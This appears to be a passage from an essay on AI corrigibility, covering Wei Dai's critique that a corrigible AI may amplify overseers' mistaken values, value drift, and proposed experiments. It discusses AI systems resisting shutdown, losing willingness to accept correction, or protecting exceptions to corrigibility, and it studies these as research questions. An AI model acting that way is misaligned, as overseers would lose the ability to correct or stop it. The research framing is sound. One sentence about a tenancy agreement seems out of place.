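A system could satisfy all five premises and still bring about a bad future if its overseer wants the wrong things. Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, treats the overseer and the AI as a single system that may start with distorted values. People can give too much weight to a current ideology, avoid arguments against their moral beliefs or choose advisers who agree with them. A corrigible AI would move towards what such people want, much as a chatbot user who misjudges how formal a letter should be ends up with one that only seems right.

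Dai concludes that corrigibility is safe only if human values also have a broad basin of attraction, so that people helped by AI would correct their moral mistakes over time. But if people would correct themselves this way, initial errors would also be tolerable in an AI that tries to learn human values directly, and Christiano's argument would favour corrigibility less clearly.

One possible reply is that corrigibility keeps mistakes reversible, whereas a system acting on its best guess about human values might make them permanent. Dai isn't convinced, because overseers with bad habits of thought could make their own mistakes permanent. Another reply is that an AI could examine moral questions roughly as people do and look for errors in its own reasoning. If it started close enough to good reasoning, it might remove mistakes faster than it added new ones. Dai worries that hardly anyone works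 on this. A deliberately generous estimate in 2022 was the equivalent of three full-time researchers.

Overseers can't detect another kind of drift by comparing the result with the original. Each generation might approve a small change in its values, and the total change might horrify the people who started the process. The first version of a tenancy agreement is the standard, but later generations may have learned something about values, so a difference from the original values doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong.

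### What experiments can test

Experiments can provide direct evidence on whether a system accepts correction, whether known tests miss known flaws, whether a repair only hides a symptom and whether an update has unexpected effects. Researchers can plant a flaw, let others try to find and remove it, and then check what is left. They have tested the basin itself much less. In his summary of the interview with Harms, Wiblin says there are essentially no benchmarks or training runs for corrigibility as a single goal.

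To test attraction directly, developers could let several models that differ in corrigibility each help design the training of its successor. The developers would have to keep their own contribution the same for every model. If the basin exists, models above some level of corrigibility should produce successors more corrigible than themselves, and models below it should produce less corrigible ones. Given the frog example, the test should also include models whose corrigibility has rare exceptions that they have a reason to protect.

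Researchers could also test for the opposing force that Harms describes. They could train small agents to accept shutdown and then train them for general competence. If the later training consistently made the agents less willing to accept shutdown, the force would be real at that scale. In the debate with Gillen, Harms suggests a simpler study, in which researchers would ask many people or AI systems what a perfectly corrigible agent would do in various situations. Broad agreement would suggest that corrigibility is a single concept that training can aim at.

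None of these experiments can show how a system will behave once it is more capable than its overseers and could stop them from correcting it. Testing such a system would expose people to the danger the test was meant to measure. Researchers can study how well a system's dispositions survive a series of smaller increases in capability, but they need a theory of why those dispositions survive before they can extend the results to a system that could prevent correction.
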